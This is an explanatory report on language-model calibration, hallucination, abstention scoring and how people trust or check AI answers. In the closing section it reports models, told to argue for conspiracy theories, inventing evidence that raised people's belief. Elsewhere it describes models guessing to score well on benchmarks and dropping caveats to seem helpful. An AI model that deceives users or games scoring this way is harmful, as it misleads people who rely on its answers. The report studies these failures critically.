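To measure calibration, a tester asks a model many questions with known answers, has it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and groups the answers by that percentage. The table shows a hypothetical model's results on 200 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
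| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The usual summary is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

average gap = (40 × 5 + 60 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 11.5 points

The answers in all three groups were right less often than the model's stated confidence implied, so this model is overconfident. Its percentages are still somewhat informative, because the answers it gave with 95 percent confidence were right more often than those it gave with 60 percent. Someone who knew the table could lower the percentages accordingly and use them.

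A small gap between confidence and accuracy is not enough to make confidence useful. The invented model got 144 of the 200 questions right, or 72 percent. If it had stated 72 percent confidence in every answer, its gap would have been zero, but nobody could have used the figure to decide which answers to check.

Reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D closely matched how often each was right, and afterwards the match was worse. A user sees only words such as "probably", which may not match the model's internal probabilities.

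### Tests that reward a guess

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' factual errors partly to how they first learn to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's estimate is that a model trained only on prediction will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The estimate borrows Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once indicates how much remains unseen.

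The general version of the argument compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine using the model's own probabilities to sort a list, half valid statements and half plausible errors. Then, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

If a model can't tell a true birthday from a false one, it will write false ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made an earlier form of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). "Calibrated" there describes the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, so the title does not mean that a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy must invent facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent a fact if it only looked up answers in a fixed list, did sums and otherwise replied "I don't know".

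Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right, even 1 percent, scores higher on average than a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

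Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and charge for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average value of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80 percent it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. If the threshold drops to 0.5, a mistake costs only 1 point and the model that is 60 percent sure should answer too. Testers can therefore vary the threshold and see whether a model becomes more careful as mistakes become more expensive.

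The argument about incentives is sound for any model that developers train or select to do well on such tests. It doesn't show how many invented facts the scoring causes, because it rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks. A comparison of two models trained under different scoring rules would be better evidence. Kalai and colleagues also accept that "right", "wrong" and "don't know" are crude categories. For example, "some time in autumn" would have been a better reply about the birthday than any exact date the model guessed.

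### Accuracy and abstention in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It tests factual recall in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5, because answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

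Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. It must therefore have answered about 12 percent wrong and given a partial answer or none to the other 9 percent.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57 percent (12 out of 21), so when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4 percent. Carbon was therefore wrong on at most about 4 percent of all questions. But its net score is at most 64, the third-highest on the list, so it answered at most about two thirds of them correctly.

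Whether a bolder or a more cautious model is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical cautious model.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 |
| Hypothetical cautious model | 60% | 2% | 38% | 58 | 54 |

Someone collecting ideas for a quiz would prefer the first model, and someone checking a drug dose might prefer the second. A low hallucination rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8 percent.

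Scores have risen fast since the benchmark appeared in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of the questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But when it didn't get the answer right, it guessed more often than Claude Fable 5 did, and the extra mistakes cancelled out the gain in accuracy. Fable 5.1's figures imply that it answered about 24 percent of all questions wrongly, twice Fable 5.2's share. The October 2026 version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions cannot explain Fable 5.2's lead over its predecessor.

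Companies' own figures need more care, because a hallucination rate means little without the questions and formula behind it. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its GPT-6 Astra announcement from 4.2 to 2 percent on launch day. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of performance. Since the older model's figure changed too, at least part of the change must have come from the measurement.

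### Is there a truth signal inside the model?

A model's internal activity might contain a signal that a statement is doubtful even when the model asserts it. To look for this signal, researchers run statements labelled true or false through an open-weight model and record its internal activity. They then train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from that activity. If the probe works on new statements, the activity contains information related to truth.

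Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most such probes rest on three bad assumptions:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale. A probe built this way has to call every statement true or false, including statements about which the model has no information.
- People's labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on a map, but the model may never have encountered Bissau.
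- The signal sits at the last token, often the full stop. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the word "Latvia" is what makes the sentence true.

Researchers built a probe that uses every token in a statement to classify it as true, false or neither. The probe can return more than one label when the evidence is unclear. They tested it on 16 open models with statements about cities, drugs and word meanings, including invented ones such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The models did not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, and they had a distinct signal for "neither". Commonly used probes did not work reliably on new material, and in some settings asking the model directly worked better.

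A model would need a "neither" signal to say "I don't know" at the right moments. However, the invented statements contain invented names, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar words. An unfamiliar name is a fair reason for a model to abstain, but detecting such names wouldn't help with a false claim about a well-known city. Real but obscure facts would make a harder test.

A more basic objection is that a signal researchers can read may not affect the answer. Cheon, for example, could detect a user's scepticism in Llama's internal activity but could not show that this signal caused Llama's behaviour. A better test is to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report interventions that link their signal to the models' outputs. Even a signal that affects the answer may be outweighed by other influences, as when models adopted puzzle solutions they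 had themselves rejected. For now, only researchers can use these methods, because users of commercial assistants have no access to the models' internal activity.

### Whether a right answer stays right

Users can, however, ask the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. Even a correct answer that never varies, and so seems to be something the model knows, can change when misleading context is added. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other assistants agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the added context showed other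 assistants giving that name.

Xu and colleagues thought a fact might hold up better if the model also knew the facts around it. Their score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by a kind of average, the geometric mean, of its success on m related questions:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly but gets four related ones right 90, 80, 50 and 40 percent of the time. The product of those four rates is 0.144, and its fourth root gives a score of about 0.62. A model that got each related question right 90 percent of the time would score 0.90.

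Tests of four open models used only facts that the model had previously answered perfectly, and compared the 35 percent best supported by its answers to related questions with the 35 percent least supported. When other assistants pressed a wrong answer or steered the discussion towards it, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points on the well-supported facts and by 23 to 29 on the poorly supported ones. Related questions are therefore a better check than repetition, though far from a guarantee. A reader who doubts an answer about a treaty could ask who signed it, where, and what it replaced, and compare those details with a reference work.

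Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure something similar from the inside. Suppose a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The Oslo claim is more fragile because the model hasn't ruled out a rival. Graded belief stability is the share of the other statements a model doesn't reject that leave its support for a claim above a threshold:

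stability = statements that leave the claim above the threshold / all statements the model does not reject

If 880 of 1,000 such statements leave the Oslo claim above the threshold, its stability is 0.88. That was the typical stability of statements about cities across 12 open models, compared with 0.71 for medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for word meanings. The probability a model gave to a claim on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. When Dies and colleagues matched claims on that probability and then challenged the models repeatedly, the less stable claims shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject.

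The result supports the idea that equally confident answers can differ in how easily they change. But the measurement depends heavily on the probes. Dies and colleagues estimate support by having a model read sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applying the three-way probe from *The Trilemma of Truth*. Their threshold comes from the weakest statement the probe classifies as believed, and it could be as low as about one third. Stability is also not good in itself, because a false belief can be stable and a model should change its answer when given good evidence.

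A model can also be inconsistent when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their estimated rate of getting all four variants right, four times each, averaged 85.8 percent.

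The drop is smaller than random mistakes would produce. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The mistakes must therefore cluster in particular tasks. Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception. Users learn more from knowing which kinds of task an assistant fails at than from knowing its average accuracy.

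Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. People got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, but each person tried a question only once, so there is no human figure for consistency. The exam also tests elementary skills more than factual knowledge, so it can't predict how consistently a model will recall a date.

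### What the text alone can show

Ordinary readers see only the words of an answer. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that no one can reliably tell a well-founded answer from a plausible invention by the words alone. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model gives the study's conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't.

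Suppose the model has only the question to go on, so it responds with the same probabilities whether or not the study exists. Honesty with a margin of error ε requires it to give the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε if the study exists, and to decline with probability at least 1 − ε if it doesn't. One set of probabilities would have to satisfy both conditions, and they add up to

2(1 − ε)

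which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. No model can do it.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the same model faces both situations. If Yamamoto had published the study, the training text might well have mentioned it, and the trained model would have different probabilities. The proof applies best to facts that left no trace in the training text. A web search also breaks the assumption, as Mason and Anand recognize, because it gives the model information beyond the question.

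Mason and Anand therefore add a proof about supervision. For example, a supervisor might reward good answers but lack the resources to check whether the Yamamoto study exists. The supervisor sees the same text either way and gives the same reward, so the model cannot learn from the reward when to answer and when to decline. The proof assumes that checking takes too many resources and that the model learns nothing useful from cases that are easier to check. In practice, a developer could check a sample of answers thoroughly, and the habit of declining might carry over to the rest. Mason and Anand limit their claim to the supervision of systems already in use, and they accept that people preparing training data can spend longer on each example. A direct link to the study would also make checking practical.

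Their own experiment indicates that text does carry some information. They put 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, to four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each possible warning sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, which means they were usually more confident in an invented answer than in a good one. Taking that confidence at face value would be misleading, but it is still informative, because reversing it would give scores of 0.64 to 0.72.

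Length was another clue, because invented answers tended to be longer. Without any checking, the models handled 75.8 percent of the questions properly. Checking 30 percent of the answers, chosen by length, raised the figure to 87.6 percent, whereas checking 30 percent at random could have raised it to about 83 percent at most. The best single signal was the entropy of each token, which is low when a model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Choosing which answers to check by entropy raised the figure to 90.2 percent. Entropy failed on citations, though, because it was lower for invented references than for real ones.

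Results from four small models aren't enough to establish how current assistants behave, and a warning sign such as length could disappear with a change in training. It is safer to conclude that an assistant's tone doesn't show whether a particular claim is true when the reader can't check it. But a reader can measure how well an assistant's confidence has matched its accuracy over many claims, since that requires only its answers and an answer key.

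One way to test this is to write 40 questions from a familiar field, look up the answers, and add ten questions about people or studies that don't exist. The tester asks for a percentage with each answer, allows "I don't know", and draws up a table like the one above. The groups will be small, so small shortfalls can be due to chance. If an assistant gives 90 percent for 20 of its answers, about 18 should be right. Getting 16 right would be no surprise, but 13 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The tester counts the ten invented items separately, because the only good replies to them are "I don't know" or that the person or study doesn't seem to exist.

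### Caution that depends on the request

An assistant that expresses doubt in a quiz may not do so when it gives advice. In Okumura (2026), *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, four models received the same business statistics with two kinds of request. In one scenario, a company's staff spent 40 percent less time writing reports after the company adopted AI, but it had improved its workflow at the same time, so the AI may not have been the cause. The models were asked either to examine causal relationships in the data academically or to give management advice that someone could present at a meeting.

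An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with inferring cause, such as another change made at the same time. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 60 answers that were cautious. For the last column, Okumura repeated the advice test and followed each answer with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | After being asked to reconsider |
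|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

The models could evidently spot the problem, but they left it out of most of their advice. How cautious they were depended heavily on the wording of the request. One scenario asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. The other five scenarios asked for a recommendation or for help explaining one, and only one answer in 200 was cautious.

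The academic request and the follow-up both mention causal relationships, so they come close to requesting the caution that Okumura was measuring. A neutral request, such as "What do these figures tell us?", would have been a fairer comparison. All six scenarios concern the adoption of AI, and Okumura sorted the advice requests into types only after seeing the results. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its grades, all for Opus's own advice, and agreed with 90 percent of them. These weaknesses make the exact percentages doubtful, but they could hardly explain a drop of more than 80 points in all four models.

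So the lack of a caveat in the advice didn't reliably indicate that the evidence was strong. A manager who wants to present the 40 percent saving can first ask in a separate chat what else might explain it, then paste those explanations into the request for the presentation. An official drafting the case for a $20 wage from California's figures could do the same.

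## How people accept a model's answers, and what makes them check

A manager can ask an assistant what else might explain a 40 percent saving, but only if they think to doubt the figure. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, makes such doubts less likely. It leads people to make commission errors, in which they act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. An official who copies a wrong wage rate from an assistant into a briefing makes a commission error. The official makes an omission error if the assistant mentions only the study that found no job losses and they never look for others.

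Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation and later in medicine, where there are still few studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of work on tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, which found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 percent. Lawyers have made the same kind of mistake with language models. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) describes the American case Mata v. Avianca, in which a court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented.

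Relying on a system that is usually right is not in itself a bias. Suppose an assistant answers 95 percent of certain questions correctly, and the person asking would get 80 percent right alone. If that person accepts every answer, they will be wrong 5 times in 100 instead of 20. The reliance becomes a bias if they could have caught some of those five errors with a moment's thought and did not try.

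To tell whether a machine caused someone's error, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. Many medical studies therefore count the cases in which someone switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. This clearly measures errors of commission, but it does not measure errors of omission.

### Experts who gave up a right answer

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI program's estimates shown beside the images. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. The program was not a language model, but few experiments measure automation bias as directly.

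The experts made better estimates overall with the program's help, but they also replaced correct estimates with wrong ones after faulty advice, at a rate of about 7 percent. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Time pressure did not make these replacements more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Since every expert worked alone first and with the program second, some changes in either direction may reflect practice or ordinary variation between two attempts.

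A second measure records how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move toward it, divided by the gap between it and their first estimate. If an expert's first estimate is 40 percent, the program's is 60 and the expert settles on 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. In experiments on advice in general, people average only about 0.3, so they tend to use advice too little. General practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk averaged about 0.54.

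The pathology experts gave the program's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and gave it more under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. But by the standard of 0.5, the experts used the estimate roughly as a sensible person would use good advice. The 7 percent is more informative than the average, which cannot show whether the experts discounted the program's estimate when it was wrong.

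Experts relied less on the program if they had more professional experience or had been more confident in the estimates they made without it. Those who felt more confident while using the program relied on it more. Certainty felt after reading a machine's answer may therefore come from the answer itself, so it is a poor reason to skip a check.

### Whether explanations help people spot errors

Language models usually explain their answers, and the explanations can sound convincing whether or not the answers are right. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in a 2025 study that users overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites that result and tests several types of explanation against each other.

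Researchers recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from the model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group different explanations.

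| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

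The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided argument helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fully support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It also tied with the two-sided argument for overall accuracy, at 60.4 percent.

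The groups were also small, each making about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that people who can't solve a problem are bad at judging someone else's solution, whatever explanation they see, since even the best groups were right only 10 percentage points more often than if they had guessed.

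People also made the opposite error. They rejected between 25 and 40 percent of the right answers, and the group with no explanation rejected the most. How much that matters depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right with probability b, then

share of correct judgements = b × (right answers accepted) + (1 − b) × (wrong answers rejected)

In the experiment b was 0.5, so the two errors counted equally. Suppose people behaved the same way with an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time. Those who saw the full reasoning would judge 72 percent of answers correctly (0.9 × 75.0 + 0.1 × 46.0), those who saw both sides 66 percent, and those who saw only the answer 59 percent. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90 percent of the time. These figures are not predictions, because people would probably become more trusting as they got used to a better assistant.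 But they show that a remedy that makes people more suspicious of every answer can do harm.

How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. Participants called the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time and the full reasoning 56.5 percent of the time, although DeepSeek produced the full reasoning while solving the problem and another model wrote the argument afterwards. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent of them correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. A reader's sense that the reasoning is incoherent may therefore be more worth acting on than a sense that it is coherent.

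Knowing the subject made a larger difference than any explanation. When shown only the answer, people judged 80 percent of answers correctly if they said they already knew the solution, and 46.7 percent if they said they could not solve the problem. Users are least able to notice mistakes on questions they cannot answer themselves, which are also the questions where an assistant is most useful.

Even careful readers may become less careful over long tasks. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several models' answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also tended to conflate criteria they were supposed to rate separately, such as correctness and relevance.

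### How people react to errors they have seen

Experience should teach people how far to trust a tool. Earlier research on simple algorithms found that people often abandon them after minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than a human adviser, a pattern called algorithm aversion. Other studies found that people preferred algorithms to human judgement. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured people's reactions to a generative AI tool in monetary terms.

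The 577 American participants first watched the tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions and get one, three or five wrong, depending on the group. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Each sale had a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price rather than their bid, so it made sense for participants to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

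| Errors in ten diagrams | Value of the chance if the tool keeps the same success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Bids fell as the tools made more errors, but only by 6 cents from the best tool to the worst, while the value of the chance fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the examples. But if that had cut every bid by the same proportion, the bid for the worst tool would have been about 15 cents. People seem to have been too cautious about the good tool and only slightly more cautious about the bad one.

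Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things is hard to predict. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that chance could explain. Mistakes in a diagram are easy to see, and the researchers showed everyone a summary of the results. People who ask an assistant about history or law seldom get feedback this clear, so they have even less to learn from.

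### What people say about trust

The most recent large survey is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes that 51 percent of people in the six countries with earlier data now use a conversational AI system weekly. Thirty-eight percent had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in 2024.

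Among people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75 percent trusted the answers, as did 76 percent of those who used it for advice and 72 percent of those who used it for news. Yet only 21 percent said they use AI because its information is more reliable than what they get elsewhere, while 64 percent chose faster and easier answers as a main reason. Most of these users trust the answers and want to save time, so they have little reason to check them.

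People who distrust AI tend not to use it, so high trust among users does not mean that using AI makes people trust it. Trust figures also depend heavily on who was asked. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a separate survey published in June, found that 44 percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users and 20 percent of the public as a whole.

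The foreword of the EBU audit says that BBC research from October 2025 found just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, "completely trust" AI to produce accurate summaries. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, which carries the press release text, says only that they "trust" it. The difference matters because someone who trusts a summary completely would see no need to check it, while someone with less trust might still check an important point. In the audit, a fifth of the assistants' answers about the news had significant problems with accuracy.

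The same research found that 42 percent of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Readers who don't open the original article can't tell whether the source or the assistant made the mistake.

It is uncertain how many people open the link. In 27 countries and territories, 4 percent of all survey respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. But only 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the 4 percent amounts to roughly two in five of those users. People may also remember clicking more often than they did.

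Chatbot users who click on links are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which is a weak check because models have done poorly at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

### What people do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied 98,007 real conversations in English, the latest from October 2025. These show how people respond to assistants in ordinary use, whereas surveys depend on memory and laboratory studies set unusual tasks. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared 44,847 of the conversations publicly, and ChatGPT users had agreed to the collection of the other 53,160. Biswas and Lin found 368,644 cases in which an assistant gave a checkable answer and the user replied to it.

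A language model labelled each reply as checking if it asked for evidence ("Where does it say that?"), challenging if it offered a rival answer ("The notice says Monday"), or accepting if the user just went on. Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers and accepted the rest. In a sample of replies, a human reader agreed with 89 percent of the checking labels and 92 percent of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

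Some of the 71 percent who accepted an answer may have checked it in another window, which the records would not show. The data also exclude people who read an answer and left. Biswas and Lin did not establish which answers were right, so nobody can say whether users questioned too few. If nine in ten answers were right, questioning 29 percent would be enough, provided that those included all the wrong ones.

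Users' doubts were concentrated in particular conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned more than 70 percent of those answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0 percent) and information seeking (12.4 percent) than in writing (5.2 percent). Technical users may notice errors more easily because a bad answer can crash their program, whereas nothing similar alerts a writer to a wrong date in an essay.

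The assistants often gave people a reason to feel that they didn't need to check. About 32 percent of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, or about 21 percent after correcting for mistakes by the program that detected these appeals. Only 1.33 percent contained a web address, though the saved records have lost some of the links that users saw. Even so, an answer was many times more likely to mention an authority than to include a web address.

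The features of an answer had little influence on what users did next. After adjustment for other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10 percent higher when an answer expressed uncertainty, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4 percent higher. When an answer included web addresses, these ratios were 73 and 86 percent higher, respectively. Links may have given users something to dispute, but assistants may also have provided them mainly to people already asking for evidence. The topic and purpose of a conversation predicted scrutiny better than the wording of the answers, though neither predicted it well.

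In this study, checking always means asking the assistant. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the same system that produced the claim, and a different answer would prove little, since models sometimes abandon correct answers when someone disagrees without giving a reason. "Which page says that?" is a better question, because the user can open the page.

### When a model argues for something false

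If people could sense falsehood in conversation, a model would persuade them less when arguing for a false claim than for a true one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The first version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, appeared in January 2026 and included three of the experiments.

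Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They rated it again after chatting with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. A separate fact-check found that 91 percent of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9, so the safeguards made no clear difference.

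On average, then, the truth had no advantage, but it did have one among the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

In the first two experiments, people also rated the model that argued for the conspiracy theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger and more informative. All the participants had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so this model was arguing for something they already partly believed. The preference may not be general, because in an analysis of all four experiments together, the models that argued against the theories got higher ratings.

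In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for the conspiracies then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The increase was smaller partly because the model refused to argue for the conspiracy in about 15 percent of the conversations, and often ended up arguing against it instead.

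The remaining 4.6 points came mostly from true statements. A model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. In the second experiment, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations that argued for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 11.5 points. Someone who checks every sentence of such an answer and finds it true can still reach a false conclusion. This is the same problem as an omission error, and checking for it means looking for what the answer leaves out.

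The fourth experiment used newer models with their ordinary safeguards. The instructions allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the conspiracy when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

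GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people who talked to it came away believing the theory less. This shows that developers can build a capable model that resists such requests. Among the other three models, the one that told the fewest falsehoods persuaded people the most, which is another sign that readers cannot expect false claims to sound weak.

These figures do not measure an everyday risk, because in ordinary use nobody has told the assistant to mislead. They apply only to people who were undecided, as the researchers did not test how the models would affect firm believers or sceptics. But readers mostly could not tell from the argument whether a claim was true or false, and that finding does apply to ordinary answers.

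Correction worked well. After the experiments, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after talking to standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction. These corrections were immediate and addressed specific claims, whereas people who pick up a false belief from an assistant outside a study may never be corrected.

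Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their views more, in both directions, while frequent users changed theirs less. Political views, age and religiosity made no reliable difference. Frequent users may have learned some caution from experience, or cautious people may keep using AI for longer.

People's willingness to post publicly followed a different pattern. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post before and after the chat and rated how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against a conspiracy cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 points. Conversations in favour raised it by at most 9 points with any of the models, and those increases could be due to chance. People seem to apply a stricter standard to what they publish than to what they privately believe. Asking "Would I post this under my own name?"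 might help people check an assistant's answer, though nobody has tested this.

### Comparing the remedies

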